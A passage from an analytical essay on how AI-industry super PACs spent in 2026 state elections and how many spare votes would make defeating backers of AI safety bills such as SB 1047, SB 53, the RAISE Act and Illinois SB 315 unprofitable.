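In safe districts, the primary largely decides who wins the seat. The four Democrats in District 67 together took 62.3% of the vote in June. In November, Pulido took 62.8% against a Republican, according to the uncertified returns in Asian Journal's *Mark Pulido wins Assembly seat spanning Los Angeles and Orange counties* (2026). Almost any Democrat who advanced would have won, so the 1,996-vote margin between Pulido and Briceño in June effectively settled the seat.

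District 12 was equally safe for Democrats, but its primary didn't decide the seat because two Democrats advanced to the November election. Elward finished second, only 428 votes ahead of a Republican. If 215 of Elward's voters had chosen the Republican instead, Lucan would have been the only Democrat in November and would very probably have won.

A seat can also be less safe than it looks. In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for US Senate in South Carolina, a state that Republicans usually win. Stan reports that she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

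The evidence that early money works better is weak. The campaign against Briceño lasted eight weeks, and the money against Ramos arrived one week before the vote. In District 12, outside groups had reported no spending by April 24, according to CalMatters' voter guide (2026). Lucan still came first in June, then lost after his supporters had five more months to spend. Mahan had more than $25 million behind him by early May but was polling at 4%, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley spent $25 million on a California governor candidate* (2026). Early money probably helps only if a group uses it to reach voters before the other side can.

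Outside money also seems to do better when the opponent has no organisation. KQED's *In This North Bay Assembly Race, Big Tech and Labor Battle* (2026) describes Elward's dozens of volunteer canvassers, most of them union members. But Briceño lost even with an organisation behind her. She was co-president of a hotel workers' union, UNITE HERE Local 11, which spent more than $200,000 on her, and the county Democratic Party supported her. Her opponents had about twelve times as much outside money and beat her to second place by only 2.2 percentage points, so her organisation probably made her expensive to defeat.

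### Cheaper in total, more expensive per ballot

The small races usually cost less in total but not per ballot. Outside groups spent 44 times as much per ballot on Pulido as on Mahan. Low turnout explains little of that difference. About 34% of the 264,876 registered voters in District 67 took part, compared with 41% statewide. If we divide spending by registered voters instead of ballots, the ratio is still about 37.

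Spending per ballot tends to be high in small races because a legislative seat is worth the same however many people vote for it. Each Assembly district elects one member with one vote, but among the districts for which criticalreport gives counts, the June total ranged from 49,112 votes in District 35 to 160,704 in District 72. California Leads had spent $516,000 supporting Andrae Gonzales in District 35 by the time of a pre-primary update, according to the CalMatters guide. That is $10.51 per ballot, and the same sum in District 72 would have come to $3.21. A donor who wants one more friendly vote in the chamber should generally prefer the district with fewer voters, even though the spending per ballot is higher there.

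A donor can also spend more per voter in a small electorate and still win. Pulido would have missed the general election if 999 of his voters had chosen Briceño, so the $9.2 million could have decided the race even if winning over each of them cost $9,200. Mahan finished with 327,477 votes, behind Steve Hilton in second place with 2,276,271 and Steyer in third with 2,109,984, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Election Results* (2026). Mahan needed at least 1.24 million of Hilton's and Steyer's voters to reach the top two, so his $22 million would have been enough only at $18 or less per voter.

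Mahan would have needed $149 million at $120 per voter, the rough price from the mail experiments. This replaces the earlier estimate of $110 million, which used a partial count.

Spending also varies widely between legislative races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, puts the spending of Meta's Texas and Illinois committees at $1.9 million. They supported 16 candidates with about a fifth of what outside groups spent to help Pulido. Statewide races can be cheap too. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican nomination for governor of Kansas. Outside groups spent about the same on Braun, who came fourth in an Illinois House primary.

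### Why win rates mislead

A committee's expected win rate has two parts:

expected win rate = *b* + *p*.

Here *b* is the average chance that a committee's candidates would have won without its money, and *p* is the average increase in that chance caused by the money. A committee can raise *b*, and therefore its win rate, just by choosing candidates who were already likely to win.

Suppose one committee supports ten candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and its money has no effect. It should expect nine or ten wins, the same as if it had spent nothing. A second committee supports candidates in ten close races and raises each one's chance of winning from 45% to 55%. It should expect only five or six wins, but on average one of those seats would have gone to the other side without its money.

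Real committees often choose the way the first one does. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, while its largest bet on a competitive race lost. In Florida, it pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the front-runner in the Republican primary for governor. Its main rival, Public First, also ran advertisements for Donalds, according to Jenkins. If a front-runner backed by both networks wins, both can claim a victory, although they want opposite policies.

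Donors can also change sides after a defeat. The Washington Examiner reported that some moved from Mahan to Xavier Becerra. Becerra won in November with almost 66% of the vote, so those donors can say they backed the governor.

Committees have reasons to advertise their records anyway. Zac Moffatt, one of Leading the Future's strategists, told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had allowed the network to expand. Donors and candidates may believe such claims, and legislators who believe them may become more cautious. A misleading win rate can therefore increase *F*, the value of votes that change out of fear.

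The record also depends on which races someone counts. KQED reported after California's June primary that Silicon Valley's preferred candidates had mostly fallen short. Firstenberg, who looked only at Grow California and California Leads, found that 11 of their 12 candidates had advanced.

Jessie Lopez finished second in her Assembly primary, 788 votes behind David Penaloza in the near-final count, and advanced to the November election. Firstenberg described her as losing the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, which wrongly suggests that the attacks on her had already kept her out of the Assembly by June.

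### Comparisons that would measure the effect

One way to estimate *p* is to compare similar open seats with and without outside spending. A researcher could take safe Democratic districts where a business-backed Democrat faced a union-backed one, then compare how the business-backed candidates did where the committees spent and where they didn't. But committees use polls to decide where to spend. They may avoid a district because their candidate has no chance or because that candidate will win anyway, and either would distort the comparison.

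A donor could measure the effect of its spending by choosing at random which races to fund. With twenty equally promising races and enough money for ten, it would draw lots to pick the ten. No political donor seems likely to agree to that, and twenty races would be too few anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the chance of winning, a researcher would need about 390 races in each group. Vote shares carry more information than wins and losses. If shares in comparable races have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a five-point effect would take about 63 races in each group. California has only 80 Assembly seats, and most of them had an incumbent on the ballot.

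Polls taken before and after the spending can help estimate its effect in a single race. Mahan polled at 4% in early May and finished with 3.5%, so there is no sign that the last month of advertising helped him. He might have done worse without it, though, because his rivals were advertising too. In District 67, the early poll came from Briceño's own campaign. Polls paid for by opposing sides can differ widely. In New York's 12th District, the two AI networks' March polls differed by nine points on Bores. An independent pollster would need to start before the first advertisement and also survey a similar district where nobody was spending.

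A committee could measure the effect of its own mail more cheaply by leaving out a random selection of precincts and comparing their official results with those of the precincts that received the mail. This would estimate how many votes the mail moved, and the committee could then work out how often a shift of that size decides a race. The comparison would not measure the effect of television and digital advertising that reached both groups.

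### The price of a seat and the price of blocking a bill

Changing one seat in the California Assembly changes one of 80 votes, while the governor can veto a bill that both chambers have passed. To compare the two offices, we need to know the cost of changing enough seats to block a bill.

A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly. If it would pass with 45, an opponent has to replace five of its supporters to bring it down to 40. If it would pass with 60, the opponent has to replace twenty. The table uses the three prices per seat estimated earlier: $4.6 million if the two technology committees changed nine results, $9.2 million if the District 67 money raised Pulido's chance of winning from zero to 100%, and $18.4 million if it raised his chance by 50 percentage points.

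| Votes for the bill | Seats to change | At $4.6M each | At $9.2M each | At $18.4M each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | $4.6M | $9.2M | $18.4M |
| 45 | 5 | $23M | $46M | $92M |
| 50 | 10 | $46M | $92M | $184M |
| 60 | 20 | $92M | $184M | $368M |

Mahan might have needed $149 million to reach the top two. Changing five seats would cost less than that at any of the three prices, but changing twenty would cost more at the two higher prices. For a bill with 50 votes, which option costs less depends on which price is right.

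The $149 million estimate is probably too low. It assumes $120 per voter, which was clearly too low in District 67, and Steyer spent $195 million on advertising without reaching the top two. Based on the earlier guess about Mahan's chances, a governorship would cost $1.1 billion. Twenty legislative seats at the highest price would cost about a third of that. A donor who started with a stronger candidate would pay less than either estimate for a governorship, but could also claim less of the credit.

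The totals for the Assembly may also be too low, because they assume that the opponent can find enough seats like District 67. Ten or twenty suitable races are unlikely to come up in one year, and many of a bill's supporters would be incumbents. The state Senate has only 40 members, so blocking a bill with the same share of support takes about half as many seats there. But each Senate district has twice as many people as an Assembly district, and only 20 Senate seats were on the ballot in 2026.

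The legislature can override a governor's veto with 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so a governor needs at least 27 Assembly members or 14 senators who won't vote to override. Supporters of a bill rarely have enough votes for an override, and some members of the governor's party who voted for the bill may be unwilling to join one.

A donor also doesn't have to fund a whole campaign alone. By Hews's count, Grow California paid more than $3.2 million to help Pulido, and California Leads, which Meta and Google mostly fund, paid about $1.26 million. Airbnb paid nearly $1 million, and the hotel industry's association nearly $900,000. Meta and Google got the benefit of a $9.2 million campaign for about a seventh of its cost because several other industries had their own reasons to oppose a union leader. If a legislator voted for an AI safety bill but got on well with landlords, hotels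 and delivery companies, the technology companies would have to pay for most of a campaign against that legislator themselves.

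## How many supporters make defeating one of them unprofitable

Legislatures in three states have passed four AI safety bills since 2024, all with more votes than they needed. A few extra votes can make attacking a single legislator a bad investment, but protecting a bill from a campaign against all its supporters can take many more.

### The roll calls

The table gives each chamber's last vote on the bill before it went to the governor. The surplus is the number of votes above a majority of all seats.

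| Bill | Chamber | Vote | Votes needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Assembly | 48–15 | 41 of 80 | 7 |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Senate | 30–9 | 21 of 40 | 9 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Assembly | 59–7 | 41 of 80 | 18 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Senate | 29–8 | 21 of 40 | 8 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Assembly | 119–22 | 76 of 150 | 43 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Senate | 58–1 | 32 of 63 | 26 |
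| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | House | 110–0 | 60 of 118 | 50 |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Senate | 52–5 | 30 of 59 | 22 |

The votes on SB 53 and SB 315 come from LegiScan, a service that tracks state bills (*CA SB53*, 2025; *IL SB0315*, 2026). The New York votes come from Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, and the Assembly vote on SB 1047 comes from CalMatters. SB 53 needed only a simple majority, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

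A bill needs a majority of all seats, so a member who doesn't vote hurts it as much as one who votes no. Fourteen Assembly members did not vote on SB 53, twice as many as voted against it. An opponent therefore only needs to get a supporter to not vote.

California's vote counts can also change after a bill passes. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for the day of the SB 1047 vote lists members who were allowed to add their votes later. On one local government bill, 15 of the 59 votes in favour were added this way. Late votes probably explain why Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the vote on SB 1047 as 49–15. They may also explain why ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that the bill had "squeaked by", although it had seven votes to spare.

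For SB 53 the difference was much larger. A California Legislature (2025) analysis, prepared before the roll call was available, gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, so 14 members probably added their support after the bill had passed. Its surplus may have been four votes when it passed, instead of 18. The bill didn't need the late supporters' votes, which suggests that they agreed with it or saw little risk in it. But some may have waited to see which way the vote was going, so a sponsor shouldn't count on all 14 in a closer contest.

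Early votes can also overstate support. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, then approved the Assembly's amendments by 29–8 in September. At least eight senators who voted for the first version did not vote for the final one. The Senate vote on SB 1047 went from 32–1 in May 2024 (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2024) to 30–9 that August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was six votes short of the 54 needed in the Assembly to override him. The other three bills had enough votes in both chambers to override a veto. The governors of California and New York signed theirs in 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Four bills are too few to show that a large majority persuades a governor to sign, especially since the later ones required less of companies. The RAISE Act was weakened even after it passed by wide margins, so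 companies that wanted a milder law got one without replacing any of its 177 supporters. Longterm Wiki reports that changes agreed before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

The bill with the largest surplus, SB 315, had 50 votes to spare in the Illinois House. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It’s Only the First Step* (Schweikert, 2026) adds that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard. A company that wants a bill to pass has no reason to attack its backers, however few there are. The surplus is therefore weak evidence of how many legislators would support a bill that the industry opposed.

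### One backer at a time

Let *k* be the number of backers, *m* the number of votes needed and *s* = *k* − *m* the surplus. (In the earlier formula for the cost of moving votes, *k* and *s* stood for other things.) In an 80-seat chamber, *m* is 41. A bill with exactly 41 backers fails if an opponent replaces one of them, but a bill with 42 still passes. A surplus of one is therefore enough to make defeating a single backer useless on that roll call, as long as everyone else votes as expected.

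Usually somebody doesn't. Members fall ill, change their minds or dislike a late amendment. A backer is pivotal when exactly *s* of the others drop out, which leaves the bill one vote short without that backer. If each of the others drops out with probability *d*, independently of the rest, then

*q* = (number of ways to choose *s* of the other *k* − 1 backers) × *d*^*s* × (1 − *d*)^(*m* − 1).

The table shows *q*, the chance that one particular seat is pivotal, for two assumed values of *d*.

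| Backers | Surplus | *q* if each drops out with a 5% chance | *q* if each drops out with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 42 | 1 | 26% | 6% |
| 43 | 2 | 28% | 13% |
| 45 | 4 | 11% | 20% |
| 46 | 5 | 4.9% | 18% |
| 48 | 7 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 49 | 8 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 52 | 11 | under 0.01% | 0.7% |

The first few extra supporters can make each seat more important. With only 41 supporters and a 10% chance of losing each one, the bill will almost certainly fail anyway, so an opponent gains little by removing another. Once the surplus is larger than the usual number of dropouts, *q* falls very quickly.

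Suppose the bill's failure is worth $200 million to a company, as in the first section's example, and a $5 million campaign raises the chance of changing a seat by 40 percentage points. By the targeting inequality, the campaign is profitable only if *q* is above 6.25%, so 46 backers are enough to make it unprofitable at a 5% dropout rate, and 49 at a 10% rate. A $300,000 campaign that raises the chance by 20 points is profitable if *q* is above 0.75%, so making it unprofitable takes 48 backers at the 5% rate and 52 at the 10% rate. The second campaign costs about an eighth as much per seat changed, but making it unprofitable takes only two or three more backers.

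By this measure, most of the roll calls had ample spare votes. SB 1047's seven in the Assembly were borderline. At a 10% dropout rate, each backer would have had a 9% chance of being pivotal, enough to justify the $5 million campaign. SB 53's eight spare votes in the Senate gave more protection, because a smaller chamber has fewer other backers who might drop out. At the same dropout rate, each senator backing the bill would have had only a 0.4% chance of being pivotal.

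Dropouts are not really independent. At least eight senators stopped supporting SB 53 between May and September, probably in reaction to the same amendments. A sponsor who expects such a loss needs enough spare votes to absorb it, plus the handful that protect individual backers. The calculation also counts only one roll call and leaves out *F*, the votes an attack might win by frightening other legislators.

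### The price of a bloc

An opponent who wants to defeat a bill with votes to spare has to change *s* + 1 seats. At *C*/*p* per seat changed, the whole bloc costs

(*s* + 1) × *C*/*p*.

If blocking the bill is worth *V*, the attack stops paying once

*s* > *V* × *p*/*C* − 1.

With 59 backers, as SB 53 had in the Assembly, *s* is 18 and the opponent has to change 19 seats. If each campaign costs $5 million and *p* is 0.4, changing one seat costs $12.5 million and changing 19 costs $237.5 million. If each campaign costs $300,000 and *p* is 0.2, changing one seat costs $1.5 million and changing 19 costs $28.5 million.

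The next table shows the smallest number of backers at which an attack loses money under this formula. All the values are assumptions, although estimates from the 2026 races range from $4.6 million to $18.4 million per changed seat in California. A dash means even 80 votes would not be enough.

| Value of blocking the bill | $300,000 per race, *p* = 0.2 | $5 million per race, *p* = 0.4 | $5 million per race, *p* = 0.2 | $5 million per race, *p* = 0.1 |
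|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 54 | 42 | 41 | 41 |
| $50 million | 74 | 45 | 43 | 42 |
| $200 million | – | 57 | 49 | 45 |
| $600 million | – | – | 65 | 53 |

The number of supporters needed depends heavily on *p*, which is the hardest quantity to measure. If blocking the bill is worth $200 million and campaigns cost $5 million, the bill needs 57 supporters when *p* is 0.4 but only 45 when it is 0.1. Using a committee's win rate as *p* would greatly overstate the number required.

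*V* is also uncertain, because companies don't publish what they would pay to stop a law. Fines under the RAISE Act can't account for much of it, since even the $28.5 million attack would cost more than nine fines of $3 million. The cost of compliance and the fear of stricter laws later probably matter more. A company that already has to follow similar rules in three states would save little by blocking them in a fourth.

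A blocked bill can also come back. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he then convened a working group to develop a framework for regulating the most advanced models. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. When a blocked bill returns like this, its opponents gain only the delay and whatever the new version leaves out.

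The same history suggests that a sponsor can make a bill's backers safer by making the bill milder, which tends to raise *s* and lower *V*, though a milder bill also does less. SB 1047 would have required developers to test models for their ability to cause critical harm, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and follow their own safety protocols. SB 53 received 11 more votes in the Assembly, though an election had changed some of the members between the two votes.

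### Luck and the number of races

The formula gives the cost of changing 19 seats on average. With *p* at 0.4, this means entering about 48 races, and if the races are independent, the opponent has only about a 58% chance of changing at least 19 seats. Targeting all 59 backers raises the chance to 91% and costs $295 million. That attack is profitable only if blocking the bill is worth at least $323 million, which is the cost divided by the chance of success.

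The table repeats this calculation for smaller blocs, using the most efficient number of races for each. The campaign is still $5 million and *p* is still 0.4.

| Backers | Seats to change | Cost by the simple formula | Value at which an attack pays, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 42 | 2 | $25 million | $38 million |
| 45 | 5 | $62.5 million | $96 million |
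| 50 | 10 | $125 million | $181 million |
| 59 | 19 | $237.5 million | $323 million |

Allowing for luck, 52 backers are enough to protect a bill whose failure is worth $200 million to an opponent, compared with 57 by the simple formula. An opponent who can follow the polls and abandon hopeless races early would pay somewhat less than these figures assume.

Luck matters far more for the cheap campaign. With *p* at 0.2, an opponent would have to enter 95 races, at a total cost of $28.5 million, to expect 19 successes. That is impossible in one election because the bill has only 59 backers. Attacking all of them would cost $17.7 million and change about 12 seats on average. The chance of changing 19 would be about 2%, so blocking the bill would have to be worth more than $950 million to justify the attack.

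That conclusion depends on the races being independent. Suppose instead that half of all years are good for the opponent, with *p* at 0.35 in every race, and half are bad, with *p* at 0.05. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of changing at least 19 seats rises from about 2% to 36%, and the attack is profitable once blocking the bill is worth about $50 million. A popular politician's endorsement can link the races, as Trump's did in Indiana. If a company buys mailers in 59 unrelated districts, the races are not linked unless voters everywhere are already turning against the incumbents.

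Linked races can also hurt a strong attacker. If *p* is 0.7 in good years and 0.1 in bad ones, averaging 0.4, an attack on all 59 seats succeeds only about half the time, compared with 91% if the races were independent.

### Seats that money can reach

An opponent can change only reachable seats, which are those up for election where spending could plausibly change the result. Call their number *r*. If the surplus *s* is at least *r*, the opponent could win every reachable seat and the bill would still pass. With a surplus of 18 in the Assembly, the opponent needs at least 19 reachable seats to defeat the bill, however much it spends.

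All 80 Assembly seats are up every two years, but few are open. If every member served the full 12 years allowed and their terms were evenly spread, one seat in six would open at each election, or about ten of the 59. Some members leave early for other offices, so the real number is often higher. An opponent that won all ten open seats would still have to defeat nine incumbents to change 19 seats. If only 25 of the 59 seats were reachable and *p* were 0.4 in each, the chance of changing 19 would be less than one in 3,000.

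Some of the seats within reach also cost more to change than others, and an opponent will start with the cheapest. Suppose the first costs $5 million and each one after that costs $1 million more than the last. Changing eight seats, the number needed to block SB 1047 in the Assembly, would cost $68 million. Changing 19 would cost $266 million, almost four times as much for fewer than two and a half times as many seats. The opponent would also need a credible challenger in each district, and may run out of challengers before it runs out of money.

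### Who takes the seat

A backer's defeat helps the opponent only if the successor votes differently. If *p* measures the rise in the chance that the seat goes to someone who opposes the bill, it already accounts for this. But polls and election results show only whether the backer is likely to lose, so to get *p* from them we have to multiply the rise in the chance of defeat by the share of successors who would not support the bill.

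If a $5 million campaign raises the chance of defeat by 40 points and half the successors would oppose the bill, *p* is 0.2 and the cost of 19 seats doubles to $475 million. In the current Assembly, 21 of 80 members did not vote for SB 53. If successors withheld support at that rate, *p* would be 0.105 and the cost would be about $905 million.

A careful opponent can do better than that by choosing its candidates. But in safe seats the successor usually comes from the same party, and committees in 2026 often supported candidates for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. In New York's 12th District, the winner had co-sponsored the same law as the candidate Leading the Future attacked. In Illinois, where no House member voted against SB 315, replacing a backer at random would almost certainly bring in another backer.

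### The weaker chamber

An opponent can choose whichever chamber is easier to block. Blocking SB 53 would have required changing 19 seats in the Assembly but only nine in the Senate. Senate districts have twice as many people, but even if changing a Senate seat therefore cost twice as much, blocking the bill there would still be slightly cheaper, at $225 million by the simple formula. For the same reason, a sponsor gains more from an extra vote in the chamber where the bill is easier to block.

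Only half the Senate is up at each election. If 15 of SB 53's 29 Senate backers were up, an opponent with a 40% chance of changing each seat (*p* = 0.4) would have about a 9.5% chance of changing at least nine. At $5 million per race, the attack would cost $75 million and pay only if blocking the bill were worth more than about $790 million. The Assembly threshold is lower, at $323 million, even though an attack there requires changing more than twice as many seats.

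The Senate figure is lower if the opponent spreads the attack over two elections, because all 29 seats come up in that time. The attack then pays if blocking the bill is worth about $165 million, but the legislature could pass the bill while the opponent waits.

Committees have even smaller margins than the chambers. SB 1047 passed one seven-member Senate committee 5–0 with two members absent, one vote more than a majority. Election spending is a poor way to exploit such a margin because a new senator does not inherit the old one's committee seats. An opponent could spend millions to unseat a committee member, and another supporter of the bill could take that place on the committee. Lobbying the existing members is much cheaper.

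### After the bill becomes law

These calculations assume that the bill comes to a vote after the election and that its backers vote as they did before. They don't apply to a law that already exists, such as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Defeating its backers that November could not undo the vote that passed it.

To repeal SB 53, opponents would need 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Even if every member who didn't vote for the bill would vote to repeal it, opponents would have to gain 20 seats in the Assembly and ten in the Senate. They would also need a governor willing to sign the repeal, or enough votes to override a veto. At $12.5 million per seat, the 30 seats would cost $375 million, before adding any margin for bad luck. Blocking the bill in the Senate would have cost $112.5 million at the same price per seat.

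Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one stage of the legislative process, but once it becomes law, its supporters can block a repeal in the same way. An opponent who attacks a law's backers is therefore more likely to be thinking about the next bill than about repeal, and should compare the cost of the attack with what that bill would do.

### Why a larger majority can be cheaper to hold

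A bill's supporters may also have to spend money to keep their majority together. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) that supporting more legislators than the bill needs to pass can cost much less than supporting the minimum.

In their model, two sides compete for legislators' votes by offering money or favours. The bill's supporter makes offers first. The opponent sees them, then decides whether to outbid the supporter for enough votes to defeat the bill. Suppose there are 101 legislators, none of whom cares about the bill, and the opponent will spend up to *W*.

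If the supporter buys exactly 51 votes, the opponent needs to win over only one of them. The supporter can't know which one the opponent will choose, so it has to pay *W* for each vote, or 51*W* in total.

With 52 votes, the opponent has to take two. The supporter now needs to pay only *W*/2 to each legislator, since any two together would then cost the opponent its whole budget. The total is 26*W*, so adding one vote has almost halved the bill's price. With a surplus of *s*, each legislator gets *W*/(*s* + 1) and the total is

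(51 + *s*) × *W*/(*s* + 1).

Sixty votes cost 6*W* and 75 cost 3*W*. If the supporter pays all 101 legislators, the opponent has to win over 51 of them to defeat the bill, so the supporter needs to pay each legislator only *W*/51, for a total of 101*W*/51, or about 2*W*. The same calculation for an 80-seat chamber gives 41*W* for a bare majority and about 3.1*W* for 59 votes.

The saving is smaller if some legislators dislike the bill, because the supporter has to compensate them as well. Suppose *W* is $100 million, 51 legislators are indifferent and each of the other 50 wants an extra $10 million to vote for the bill. The cheapest majority is now 72 votes, which costs about $537 million. Buying all 101 votes would cost $698 million, and buying only 51 would cost $5.1 billion.

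When a bill has more supporters than it needs, its opponents have to divide their money among several races. Meta's two committees kept $40 million after their refunds. If a bill had no votes to spare, they could spend all of it on defeating one legislator. To overcome SB 53's majority in the Assembly, they would have to win 19 races, with $2.1 million for each.

But several of the model's assumptions fail in elections. In the model, a legislator who accepts an offer votes as agreed, whereas a campaign only changes the chance that someone else will hold the seat when later votes are taken. The model also lets the opponent approach any legislator, but a campaign can change the result in only some seats. And because legislators have their own opinions, parties and voters, a bill's supporters don't start with 101 indifferent people or have to pay *W* for each vote. So the totals of 51*W* and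 2*W* are not estimates of what it would cost to defend an AI safety bill.

The order of moves can also differ from the model, in which the supporter commits its money before the opponent acts. In an election, a group that defends a bill's backers can keep a reserve and spend it where attacks appear. If one dollar of defence cancelled one dollar of attack, a reserve equal to the attacker's budget would be enough to protect every backer. Indiana's Senate leader had much less than that, and the money was spread too thinly to save most of the incumbents.

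A surplus of votes reduces the reserve needed to save the bill, because the defenders can lose some races and still have a majority. If a bill had 18 votes to spare and an opponent spent $1 million against each of 25 backers, the defenders would have to hold only seven of those seats. Matching the opponent's spending in seven races would cost $7 million, provided the opponent couldn't move its money in time.

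## When extra votes do not protect a legislator

The break-even formula assumes that a company attacks a bill's backers to change one roll call. Extra votes protect those backers much less if the company has another aim, such as removing the person who wrote the bill or frightening legislators who might vote for the next bill.

### Sponsors, chairs and leaders

A bill's sponsor negotiates the amendments, persuades colleagues to vote for it and can bring it back if it fails. State Senator Scott Wiener, for example, introduced SB 53 the year after the governor vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

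Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of becoming law while its sponsor is in office and a 70% chance otherwise. If blocking it is worth $200 million to a company, removing the sponsor is worth $20 million. A campaign that raises the chance of removing the sponsor by 40 percentage points is worth $8 million, so the company has an expected gain of $3 million if the campaign costs $5 million. This is true whether the bill has 45 backers or 70. Removing a sponsor is also easier than replacing an ordinary backer with an opponent, because removing the sponsor can hurt the bill's chances even if the successor supports it.

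Extra supporters help only if one of them can take over the sponsor's work. Having sponsors from both parties makes this easier and forces the bill's opponents to campaign in both parties' primaries.

In many legislatures, a committee chair decides which bills get a hearing, and a bill that never gets one usually dies without a vote. Committees can also weaken a bill before the full chamber votes on it. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that amendments ahead of a committee vote replaced the division with a board inside an existing agency. The Assembly later passed the bill with 48 votes, and a larger majority would not have restored the division.

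Presiding officers usually appoint committee chairs and influence which bills reach the floor. Most have safe seats and large campaign funds, so winning their goodwill usually costs a company less than defeating them. But a leader also has to keep the support of colleagues. If most of the majority party backs a bill, the party's leader takes a risk by blocking it, and a chair who supports the bill but loses an election is likely to be succeeded by another supporter. Extra backers help in both cases, especially if they belong to the majority party.

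### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after 48 Assembly members and 30 senators, almost two-thirds of the legislature, had voted for it. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and be able to switch off models under their control. They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

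Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and warned that it might give people a "false sense of security". His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) also notes that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor has more reason than most legislators to worry about losing them.

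Brice describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry against the bill. Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much it mattered. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that September, by the count of California Compute, a website that follows the state's AI policy, so he wasn't against all AI regulation. But the industry had good reason to concentrate on him, because blocking the bill in the Assembly would have meant changing eight seats. That would have cost $100 million at the earlier price of $12.5 million each.

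Extra votes do little to protect a bill from a veto until there are enough to override it. In the California Assembly, a bill with 53 votes is as exposed to a veto as one with 41. A 54th vote makes two-thirds, but it helps only if the Senate also reaches two-thirds and members are willing to defy the governor. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

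### A seat brings votes on other bills

A company that cannot stop one bill may still want to influence who wins a seat, because the winner will vote on many other bills. The seat is worth the sum of *q* × *V* over all the bills the company cares about, where *q* is the chance that the legislator's vote decides a bill and *V* is what the outcome is worth to the company.

Suppose a company expects three bills a year that are each worth $50 million to it, and the seat has a 1% chance of deciding any one of them. Each bill then adds $500,000 to the seat's value. A new California legislator who stays for the full 12 years will vote on 36 such bills, so the seat is worth $18 million. With *p* at 0.4, a $5 million campaign brings the company an expected $7.2 million. If the new member leaves after six years, that falls to $3.6 million, which is less than the campaign cost.

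More backers for an AI safety bill do not protect a legislator unless they also agree on taxes, data centres and everything else the company cares about. Term limits give some legislators more protection, because if a backer has to leave in two years anyway, the company can wait and compete for the open seat.

The best evidence that outside money affects many laws at once comes from the states where *Citizens United* ended bans on independent spending. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compares each of these states with a weighted mix of other states whose policies had followed the same path before the ruling. It estimates that the ruling lowered the top corporate income tax rate by about 4%, for example from 7% to about 6.7%. The fall was about 8% in states that had banned spending by corporations but not by unions. Laws on civil lawsuits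 also became friendlier to business. Laws on abortion, guns and the seizure of private property did not change significantly.

These results suggest that companies gain most on matters that affect business broadly. The study doesn't show whether the gains came from electing different people or from changing how incumbents behaved. In states that had bans, independent spending by corporations and unions was only about a fifth of what candidates for governor and the legislature raised. Gilens and colleagues suggest that the amount spent may matter less than officials' knowledge that a company could spend more if they opposed it.

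### How a threat can work without being carried out

In *Capture by Threat* (2003), Dal Bó and Di Tella describe a policymaker who chooses good policies in order to be re-elected. If interest groups can harass the policymaker, good policies survive only in some circumstances. An honest and able official may choose a bad policy because the good one would bring too much personal harm.

Di Tella told the economics website ProMarket that he had known several officials who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. Companies could hurt them with smear campaigns or long lawsuits, and their parties often left them to face the attacks alone. The 2003 model implies two remedies, which are to make harassment more expensive and public office more rewarding. The second remedy could backfire when the threat is a well-funded opponent, because legislators with more to lose from defeat are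 easier to frighten. A party's promise to defend its members would help more.

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, use threats to explain why interest groups spend so little compared with what they gain. American sugar producers gained more than $1 billion from federal protection in 1998, but their committees contributed only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle.

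In the model, a group deals with both candidates in a race. Suppose it offers the stronger candidate $2,000 for supporting its policy and threatens to give the opponent $10,000 if the candidate refuses. Refusing costs the candidate $2,000 and gives the opponent $10,000, so the offer has the same force as a $12,000 gift. If the candidate agrees, the group never pays the $10,000, and public records show only the $2,000.

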